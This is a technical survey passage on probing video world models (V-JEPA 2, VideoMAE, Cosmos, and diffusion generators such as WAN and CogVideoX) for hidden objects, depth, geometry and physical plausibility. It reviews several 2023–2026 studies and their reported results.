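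For boxes, a badly fitted probe probably doesn't explain the result, since the distance $e$ requires no fitting and gives nearly the same answer. The result for the stationary ball is less clear. In the first slot, the transferred probe found a ball in 97% of the scenes that had never contained one. Its readings then went from 50% to 2% and back to 58%, while the distance measure declined steadily. Each slot has its own separately fitted probe, so the dip at 0.53 seconds probably comes from that slot's probe rather than from the prediction, but an overseer with only that reading would have concluded that the ball was gone.

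Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern for depth. A probe fitted on V-JEPA 2's encoded latents had an average depth error of 0.182 on real future frames and 0.246 on the model's predictions of them, slightly worse than the 0.241 from always guessing the typical layout of a room. Refitting the probe on the predictions reduced the error to 0.223. The predictions therefore contain some depth information that the original probe missed, but the refitted probe still couldn't recover much of what was readable from the real frames.

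### The surviving trace

Counting scenes as present or absent hides how close the decision was. For ViT-H and a moving ball, the average $e$ drops only from +0.014 to −0.030 between the first two slots, and that small change is enough to take the count from 92% to zero. Without a ball, $e$ would be −0.094. Xie and Alanwar therefore also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from the absent version to the present one:

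$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \hat z - z_{\text{absent}},\; z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rangle}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert^2}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 corresponds to the version with the object absent, and 1 to the version with it present. At 0.53 seconds, $\alpha$ was 0.43 for the moving ball, 0.14 when no ball was ever shown and 0.87 for the copy of the last view. The prediction thus retains $(0.43 - 0.14)/(0.87 - 0.14) \approx 40\%$ of what copying the last view would retain. For a moving box, this share falls from 41% after half a second to 14% after three seconds.

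In the exit control, $\alpha$ is only 0.15–0.19 for the moving ball, so the trace reflects more than the presence of a ball somewhere in the clip. The trace also lies in the direction that distinguishes a ball from no ball, which makes it less plausible that all of it is irrelevant residue.

V-JEPA's training loss may explain why an uncertain prediction would come out as "absent". Suppose that a coordinate of the latent is 1 if the ball is at a given spot and 0 if not, and that the ball is there with probability $p$. Under the absolute-error loss, predicting $v$ costs on average

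$$p(1-v) + (1-p)v = p + (1-2p)v.$$

If $p$ is below one half, the prediction with the lowest expected error is $v = 0$. A predictor that gives the ball a 40% chance of being there should then produce the same output as one that gives it a 0% chance. Real latents aren't this simple, and the measured $\alpha$ is well above the level without a ball. But we could in principle read "no person behind the van" from a model whose best estimate is a 40% chance of a person. Xie and Alanwar suggest calibrating their measures on a predictor trained where the true probabilities are known, which nobody has done yet.

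### When most of the frame is hidden

In the main test the model receives everything except the strip, whereas V-JEPA's whole-clip training masks hide about 90% of the frame. To come closer to the training conditions, Xie and Alanwar masked a block ahead of the ball in every frame, showed the ball for 2.1 seconds before it entered the block, and hid a random 90% of the patches elsewhere. ViT-H then kept the ball in 87–100% of scenes for 1.1 seconds. In the control without a ball, the figure was 70% in the first slot and 2% afterwards. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds.

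They suggest that the predictor normally fills a gap from its surroundings at the same moment and uses the past only when little else is available. Consistent with this, when the last four frames showed the ball again, the prediction changed only in the slot right next to them, from 0% to 15%, although a ball visible before and after a gap was presumably there in between. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because their training experiments don't support it. Predictors trained with whole-clip masks alone did learn to carry a ball forward from earlier frames. The less favourable condition is also the more realistic one, because a robot's camera usually delivers the whole frame.

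### What further training changes

Brief training on containers removed the failure with boxes. The researchers froze ViT-H's encoder and trained its predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. For a moving box, the share of scenes in which the prediction contained the ball rose from 5% or less to 100% at every delay, with both controls at zero. A high score was expected because the test and training scenes came from the same renderer, but the share was still 85–97% with natural video as the background.

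The trained predictor can keep filling in a ball even when the final frames show that the ball is gone. In the strip test, it did this in 65–100% of scenes until 1.6 seconds. An overseer using the predictor would miss fewer objects but detect more that aren't there.

Training on natural video changed which mistake the predictor makes. With masks that hide a region from some moment until the end of the clip, the predictor kept a moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds, but mostly in the wrong place. After 0.8 seconds, 77% of its predictions were closest to a version in which the ball had stopped where it was last visible. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) reports much the same behaviour in 9,600 clips from 23 video world models. When an object comes back into view, the models resume its action where it left off.

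Another run continued ViT-L's training with V-JEPA's usual whole-clip masks and updated the encoder too. The model then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, although it still lost most stationary ones. Latent prediction itself can therefore teach a model to keep track of a hidden object. Clip length, masking ratio and several other details differed from the original training, and the experiments don't show which of them mattered.

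In videos of real hands, the encoder also contributes to the failure. Xie and Alanwar pasted a coin onto the open palm in videos of hands closing. A linear probe on the hand's patches detected the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once it had closed. When they trained only the predictor on such clips, it learned a shortcut, predicting a coin in a hand that had held one even if the coin had been removed before the hand closed. When they also trained the encoder and included clips with the coin removed, the model got all eight held-out events right. It also did well on four events from two people it had not been trained on, but only five of these twelve events had a version with the coin removed.

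### IntPhys scores and hidden balls

The container training also raised ViT-H's accuracy on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, which looks like confirmation that the benchmark measures object permanence. To check, the researchers trained other predictors on variants of the same scenes without container masks:

| Training of ViT-H's predictor | IntPhys accuracy | Moving ball kept at 1.07 s | Ball in a closed box kept |
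|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the release | 84.2% | 3% | 0–17% |
| Container scenes | 93.3% | – | 100% |
| No container masks | 94.3% | 88% | 0–30% |
| No container masks, nothing moves | 93.8% | 18% | 0–30% |
| No container masks, objects jump at random in every frame | 88.7% | 58% | 0–30% |

A predictor can gain ten points on IntPhys and still lose track of a ball in a box. Predictors trained on moving scenes score almost the same on IntPhys as those trained on motionless scenes, but the two differ by 70 points on a moving ball. The models trained on real hands had the lowest IntPhys scores, 27% and 31%, which are well below chance. The ranking of the variants also depends on how the surprise scores are combined across context lengths.

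The last row casts doubt on the hidden-ball test too. No object stayed in place in those training scenes, yet the predictor trained on them kept a hidden stationary ball in 88–100% of scenes. Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that adapting to the renderer's images may be enough to raise the score. This objection applies less to the box result, because only training with containers produced it.

None of this carried over to IntPhys 2, where the container-trained predictor still scored between 51% and 54%. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead left V-JEPA 2 frozen and added a small trainable memory that feeds patches from earlier frames into the predictor. Accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose from 52.57% to 54.35%, or nine more correct pairs out of 506, which is too few to show that the memory helps.

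Xie and Alanwar had first tested V-JEPA 2's prediction error on filmed magic tricks, where it worked no better as a measure of surprise. The error tracked the amount of motion in the clip and did not pick out the moments that viewers had rated as surprising. Less motion doesn't always lower the error, though. Hristov and colleagues found that replacing a clip of colliding or falling objects with one repeated frame usually raised it.

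### VideoMAE and Cosmos under the same test

VideoMAE predicts pixels, so Xie and Alanwar compared its reconstruction of the strip with the pixels of each version. The large model retained only the biggest ball, for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller models retained none. Xie and Alanwar had first used a plain-coloured ball, but in 73–100% of scenes the model then appeared to retain a ball it had never been shown. This happened because VideoMAE's training target rescales each patch by its own contrast, which makes any plain patch resemble a plain ball. They fixed the problem by using a chequered ball.

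Cosmos predicts a video as a sequence of discrete codes, using only the past. For this model, the researchers took the log-likelihood of the moment when the box opens with the ball inside and subtracted the log-likelihood of the same moment without the ball. They then subtracted the same difference in a control clip. A positive result means the ball's presence raises the log-likelihood more than it does in the control.

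| Box | Hidden for | Compared with a box never shown with a ball | Compared with a ball that left the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

Cosmos passes both controls only when the box is stationary. When the box moves, Cosmos passes the first control but fails the exit control, because it favours a ball whenever one was recently visible, wherever the ball went. Cosmos and V-JEPA 2 thus both fail when something else carries the object away, which also happens when a robot's gripper or a person's hand closes around an object and moves.

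All the two-version tests of V-JEPA 2's strip and boxes use one renderer, one row, one speed and rigid boxes, and there is no equivalent test on real occlusions. The study also leaves out V-JEPA 2-AC, the version robots use for planning, whose predictor takes the robot's actions as input. An overseer would most want to read that predictor. V-JEPA 2.1 is also untested and may behave differently. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) had models pick the true continuation of a household video from eleven segments of the same video. V-JEPA 2 was right 42–44% of the time, barely better than the 40% achieved by choosing the segment most like the current one. V-JEPA 2.1 was right 74% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing the most similar segment, so its predictor adds far more. However, the task tests whether a prediction matches the right moment, not whether it contains a particular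 hidden object.

### PhiJEPA: filling in a still image

In *PhiJEPA*, Yamada and Tsai (2026) report a much better result for a predictor trained on still photographs. They covered the T-shaped block in 300 PushT images with a coloured square and had the predictor fill in latents for the covered patches. They then searched 3,300 uncovered images for the one with the nearest latent. They counted a match if the agent and block positions in the two images were within 20 units of each other and the block angles within 20°. This works like a nearest-neighbour probe whose examples are encoded latents and whose inputs are partly predicted ones. The match rate was 53% with the predictor, compared with 39% when each covered patch took the latent of its nearest visible neighbour and 16% when the encoder processed the covered image directly.

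This is consistent with the results for V-JEPA 2, because PhiJEPA's predictor fills in a gap from the rest of the same image, including any part of the block that sticks out from under the square, and doesn't have to remember anything. V-JEPA 2's predictor also seems to rely on what surrounds a gap at the same moment, which can't reveal a completely hidden ball. Some of the 53% may also come from the search, since the candidates include neighbouring frames from the same recordings. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) found that a frozen predictor of this kind can also fill in missing patches for other image encoders, with the largest benefit when most of the image is covered.

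The completed latents also helped a planner. With the block covered at the start, they raised its success rate from 33% to 59%, though copying the nearest visible patch gave 55%. The predictor's advantage was clearer when the image was also blurred, raising success from 33% to 65%. A simpler version of the model, trained without image corruption or the second prediction stage, planned just as well on sharp images (63%). Its best match rate in the search was only 16%, so a readout can evidently miss state that a planner can use.

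In all these tests, the square's distinctive colour marked the patches the system had to fill in. A robot's own arm or a passer-by would have no such marking, so the system would first have to infer that something was behind them.

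## Video diffusion models: depth, geometry, motion and physical plausibility

Unlike V-JEPA 2's predictor, which outputs latents, a video diffusion model outputs video, so an overseer could check its predictions with an ordinary object tracker. Probing the diffusion model's activations could still help catch a bad prediction before the video is finished, or read quantities that pixels don't show directly, such as depth. Much of the evidence comes from three openly released generators: WAN, CogVideoX and LTX-Video.

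### From noise to video

These generators first compress a video with a VAE, unlike DIAMOND, which works on the pixels themselves. Let $x$ be the compressed clip and $\epsilon$ random noise of the same shape. Training mixes the two at a random noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x + \sigma\,\epsilon .$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives this mixture and a text prompt $c$, and learns the direction from the noise to the clip by minimising

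$$\lVert v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (x - \epsilon) \rVert^2 .$$

To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise ($\sigma = 1$) and repeatedly moves a small distance $h$ in the predicted direction:

$$z_{\sigma - h} = z_\sigma + h\, v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c).$$

After perhaps 50 steps, the VAE's decoder turns the result into frames. CogVideoX and some older models use other mixing weights and targets, but the principle is the same. The network is a transformer that processes all frames together, so each step removes noise from the whole video rather than moving forward in time.

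In diffusion papers, "latent" refers to $x$, but most of the probes below use the transformer's activations. To get activations for a real clip, researchers compress it and add noise at a chosen level, as in training, then run the frozen network once with an empty prompt and store the output of a chosen layer. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *From Image to Video* (Vélez, Polanía and colleagues, 2025) both use this method.

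The layer and the noise level both affect what a probe can read. Huang and colleagues found that middle layers with a little noise worked best in every generator they tested. They suggest that early layers haven't yet formed high-level features, while late layers specialise in producing the image. With almost no noise, the network has little to remove, while too much noise hides most of the clip. Vélez and colleagues found the best features about two thirds of the way through V-WALT, a 24-block generator. A little noise helped with most tasks, but object tracking worked best with none.

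Noise should hide small objects first. Suppose a region covers $n$ patches and differs from its background by $c$, and each patch has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 before mixing. Averaging over the region gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\frac{(1-\sigma)\,c\,\sqrt n}{\sigma}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.8$, this is $0.25c$ for a single patch and $2.5c$ for 100 patches. A probe might therefore still detect a wall, which covers many patches, at a noise level where it can no longer detect a glass on a shelf.

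### Depth in half-finished images

Work on reading a scene from a generator's activations began with still images. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion, using 15 steps for each, and kept 617. Other models labelled each finished image with a depth map and an outline of its main object. The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict these labels from the generator's activations, with a separate probe for every layer and step.

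| Probe reads | Object outline (Dice), step 5 | Object outline (Dice), step 15 | Depth error, step 5 | Depth error, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's activations | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| VAE's activations | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Randomised generator, best result | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

Dice measures overlap, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The labels come from the finished image, so these probes predict what it will show. At step 5, the decoded image still looks like noise to a person, but the probe can already outline the object that will appear.

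Chen and colleagues also edited the activations during the first five steps so that the probe would place the object elsewhere. In the resulting images, the object's median overlap with its new target was 0.69, compared with a baseline of 0.46. The model therefore uses at least some of the information the probe decodes.

### Geometry and motion in video generators

Huang and colleagues extended this kind of test to video. Their probe, a transformer with four blocks, reads activations from four frames and predicts depth, camera pose and a point map, which gives the 3D position of every visible pixel relative to the first frame's camera. The labels come from VGGT, a 3D reconstruction model that had access to all the frames. One dataset consists of videos circling single objects, and the other shows large, cluttered scenes. Lower errors and higher camera scores are better:

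| Model | Objects, points | Objects, depth | Objects, camera | Scenes, points | Scenes, depth | Scenes, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.209 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.214 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.231 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1 (14B) | 0.284 | 0.151 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
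| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.145 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so its results show how much the probe can work out by combining frames itself. It does about as well as V-JEPA on depth but much worse on points and camera pose. Fast3R was trained directly on 3D reconstruction, and its training data included the object videos but not the scenes. On the scenes, WAN beats Fast3R on all three measures.

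CogVideoX does worse than V-JEPA on five of the six measures, so learning to generate video isn't enough to produce this result. WAN is also far larger than V-JEPA. On a smaller set of object videos, the 1.3-billion-parameter WAN's point error was 30% higher than the 14-billion version's, though the larger WAN also had better training data. Making CogVideoX larger didn't help.

Vélez and colleagues isolated the effect of video by training the same architecture on either videos or single frames from them. Training on video cut the camera-pose error from 2.095 to 0.826 and raised the point-tracking score from 0.449 to 0.756. The depth error fell only from 0.199 to 0.185, which makes sense because a single frame contains a lot of information about depth.

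V-WALT compared less favorably with self-supervised encoders than WAN did. Its largest version, with 1.9 billion parameters, had a depth error of 0.124, compared with 0.123 for a V-JEPA and 0.117 for a VideoMAE with 600 million parameters each. Its camera error was 0.617, compared with 0.409 for V-JEPA and 0.583 for VideoMAE. The three models scored between 0.708 and 0.737 on point tracking. More training didn't always help, as camera pose was easiest to read from a smaller V-WALT about a quarter of the way through training.

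### Plausibility in WAN, CogVideoX and LTX

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked whether generators distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Instead of adding fresh noise to a benchmark clip, they ran the sampler backwards from the clean clip:

$$z_{\sigma+h} = z_\sigma - h\, v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c).$$

This approximates the path the model would have taken to generate that clip. They took 100 steps, averaged each block's activations over all patches, and fitted linear probes on 60% of the data.

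Across IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on WAN classified 81.3% of single clips correctly, compared with 71.4% for probes on V-JEPA 2. CogVideoX and LTX also beat the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE encoders. Probes on the VAE's output alone scored 50%, so the transformer must have made the information linearly readable.

The ranking is less secure than it appears, because these numbers are averages over all blocks and V-JEPA 2's uninformative early layers lower its average. WAN's best block reached 88.9%, no better than V-JEPA 2's best layers in Joseph and colleagues' IntPhys tests.

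Using linear probes also makes generators look better relative to encoders. When Punzo and colleagues compared probe types, LTX-Video got 50.2% of the MVP pairs right with linear probes, more than any of the V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders. With attentive probes, it rose to 83.0%, but the encoders scored 90–95%. On IntPhys 2, its attentive probe got 48.4% of scenes right, compared with 59–74% for the encoders. They used a distilled LTX-Video, which may differ from the version that Esmati and colleagues tested. Still, a generator's lead with linear probes evidently doesn't mean that it holds more information about plausibility. When Esmati and colleagues ran their own linear probes on IntPhys 2, generators and encoders all scored between about 55% and 68%.

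LTX-Video's score on MVP does depend on motion. Shuffling the frames cost its attentive probe 49 points, more than for any encoder.

Esmati and colleagues also probed for physical quantities in simulated videos of a ball flying through the air. Linear probes read its initial position with an R² of at least 0.99 from all three generators. For initial velocity, R² was 0.88 with WAN and about 0.99 with the other two, similar to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. The simulator also varies mass and size, but the study reports no probes for them. Without air resistance, a ball's path doesn't depend on its mass, so mass couldn't be read from these clips unless it was linked to something visible, and a fair test would need collisions.

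### What running the sampler backwards changes

When Esmati and colleagues used 20 backward steps instead of 100, accuracy with WAN fell from 82% to 57%, although the clips could still be reconstructed well. They conclude that the physical information lies along the exact backward path. Their bound on the error in following that path is proportional to the step size, so it is about five times as large with 20 steps as with 100. A more accurate solver, also with 20 steps, recovered part of the lost accuracy, which supports their explanation.

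But other probes find information about plausibility after researchers add fresh noise, so an exact path can't be necessary for all of it. Running the sampler backwards produces noise that still holds enough information to regenerate the clip, whereas adding fresh noise erases the clip as $\sigma$ approaches 1. This helps to explain how the best blocks could exceed 76% accuracy even close to pure noise.

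### A probe that recognises the generator

The IntPhys clips all come from a simulator, but Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, used AI-generated videos that people had rated for physical plausibility. They added noise to 3,563 clips from seven generators, ran them through CogVideoX-2B, and fitted linear probes on its activations. They report AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random plausible clip above a random implausible one, so 0.5 is chance. The probe on the best of the five layers they tested scored 0.638 at a fairly high noise level, compared with 0.537 for a probe on the VAE's output.

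A probe could get such a score by recognising which generator made a clip. Suppose generator A's videos are plausible 60% of the time and generator B's 20%, with equal numbers of each. A probe that ranks every A clip above every B clip, and guesses otherwise, has an AUC of

$$0.75 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac12\left(0.75 \times \tfrac13 + 0.25 \times \tfrac23\right) \approx 0.71,$$

because A made 75% of the plausible clips and a third of the implausible ones. This beats the real probe without using any physics.

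The activations clustered strongly by generator, so Tang and colleagues trained and tested probes within one generator at a time. The AUC ranged from 0.534 to 0.712 and averaged 0.611. When they applied a probe to clips from a different generator, the average fell to 0.538. The activations thus carry some information beyond the generator's identity, but most of what a probe learns seems specific to one generator's mistakes.

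They also removed the part of the activations that correlates with an automatic score of how well a video matches its prompt, which they used as a rough measure of quality, and the AUC hardly changed. Neither control rules out that the probe recognises the type of scene, which could raise the AUC if, for example, a generator handles liquids better than colliding solids.

### Choosing and steering videos during generation

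Tang and colleagues then trained a small verifier network for each of three generators. They trained each verifier on finished clips from its own generator, with noise added and human ratings as labels. On held-out clips, the AUC was between 0.657 and 0.684. The held-out set for CogVideoX-2B had only about 50 clips, so the standard error of its AUC is about 0.08.

During generation, the verifier scores four unfinished videos. The system drops two after about 20 of the 50 steps and another after 30. These are the scores for CogVideoX-2B on PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical phenomena:

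| Method | Score | Time per video |
|---|---|---|
| One video, published result | 0.370 | 204 s |
| Four videos, random choice | 0.490 | 477 s |
| Four videos, verifier drops three early | 0.515 | 490 s |
| Four finished videos, verifier picks one | 0.515 | 778 s |

A random choice from four videos should be no better on average than one video, although Tang and colleagues attribute much of the gain over the single video to generating several. The published result probably comes from different settings or a different run of the scoring system, so the verifier's contribution is closer to the 0.025 by which it beats random choice. Selection hardly helped CogVideoX-5B (0.363 to 0.365). It raised WAN's score from 0.569 to 0.612, but that comparison had no random-choice control.

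The verifier can also steer a video during generation. At some steps, the system changes the unfinished video in the direction that raises the verifier's score. Adding steering to selection raised CogVideoX-5B's score from 0.365 to 0.496, which is much stronger evidence that the verifier's readings are useful. Steering had no measurable benefit on WAN, where an AI judge found the steered and original videos equally good for 157 of 160 prompts.

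### Do these probes transfer to live generation?

Activations from a noised real clip correspond to encoded latents, and activations recorded during generation correspond to imagined ones. With a perfect generator, the two would have the same distribution, because training aims to make the unfinished videos at each noise level match the distribution of real clips with that much noise added. With actual generators the distributions differ, perhaps most when the generator produces something impossible.

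A probe trained on noised real clips could make wrong predictions during generation even if the generator were perfect. Suppose a very noisy state is equally compatible with a ball bouncing left and a ball bouncing right. The probe's training data includes both outcomes for such states, so it predicts a position in the middle. But with a deterministic sampler, the state leads to only one outcome. A probe trained on states from the sampler's own runs, with the finished video as the label, could learn to predict that outcome.

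| Study | Probe fitted on | Probe applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, Vélez and colleagues, Punzo and colleagues | Existing clips with added noise | The same kind of input |
| Esmati and colleagues | Benchmark clips run backwards | The same, plus finished generated clips run backwards |
| Chen and colleagues | Live states | Live states |
| Tang and colleagues | Finished generated clips with added noise | Live states |

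Only Tang and colleagues fit a readout on something other than live states and then apply it, frozen, to live states. They don't compare its live scores with human ratings of the resulting videos, so the evidence for transfer is indirect, from the selection and steering results. They also trained the readout on the generator's own output rather than real footage.

A direct test for position or depth would be fairly easy. Researchers could record activations during generation, measure the objects in the finished video with a tracker, and compare a transferred probe with a refitted one. None of these studies did this, so we don't know whether the geometry readings from WAN would stay as accurate while it generates video.

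### Why a model can render a violation it can detect

Esmati and colleagues suggest that generators encode physics that their videos violate. Their probes show that a generator's internal states can be used to separate possible from impossible benchmark clips, but not that those states reflect errors in the generator's own videos. The verifiers give more direct evidence because they were trained on each generator's own clips, but an AUC below 0.7 is modest.

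Hassan, Messaoud and colleagues (2026), in *Proprio*, tested this without a probe. They add noise to a finished video and measure how badly the generator predicts the direction back to it:

$$S(x) = \mathbb E_{\sigma, \epsilon}\, \lVert v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (x - \epsilon) \rVert^2 .$$

In 82.2% of pairs, the error was lower for a real video than for the model's own physically flawed version. Real and generated videos also differ in texture and other details, so this preference may not reflect physics. Comparing only the model's own videos avoids this problem. With a fast version of WAN, choosing the best of 16 videos by a form of this error raised the share judged physically sound on a set of hard prompts from 47.8% to 58.3%, compared with 53.9% when choosing by V-JEPA 2's surprise. The best-performing form of the error gave extra weight to moving regions.

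A generator can therefore have a high error on a video it produced itself. Normal sampling never computes this error, because computing it requires the finished video. The model only moves in its predicted direction at each step, and an early mistake can affect all later steps.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, traced such mistakes in the 1.3-billion-parameter WAN, mainly with a prompt about a falling basketball. During the first few denoising steps, the model's attention to the word "basketball" highlights several possible positions in each frame, and by about step 5 of 50 only one remains. In one failed video, attention in one frame was strongest at a low position at step 2. At step 3, the ball's position in an earlier frame settled high up, and attention in the later frame became stronger at a high position than at the low one. In the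 finished video, the ball hung in the air.

They blame WAN's position encoding, which makes patches attend too strongly to the same spot in other frames. Weakening this effect in the first five steps raised the share of physically plausible videos on a broader benchmark from 29.5% to 39.9%. The setting required tuning, but the improvement supports their explanation.

A signal that can be read from a model also doesn't necessarily control its output. Li and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that followed the ball's path. Disabling one group made the path collapse, while disabling the other hardly changed it. In WAN, plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30, but Esmati and colleagues found that adding noise around blocks 3 to 5 most reduced plausibility as measured by their probe.

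Later steps may be unable to correct an early mistake even if it is detectable in the activations. Chen and colleagues couldn't effectively move an object in Stable Diffusion by editing only the later steps. This may also be why steering had so little effect on WAN, since it began long after the basketball's path was fixed. To change the outcome, an overseer would then need a reliable reading within the first few steps, when noise is most likely to hide a small object.
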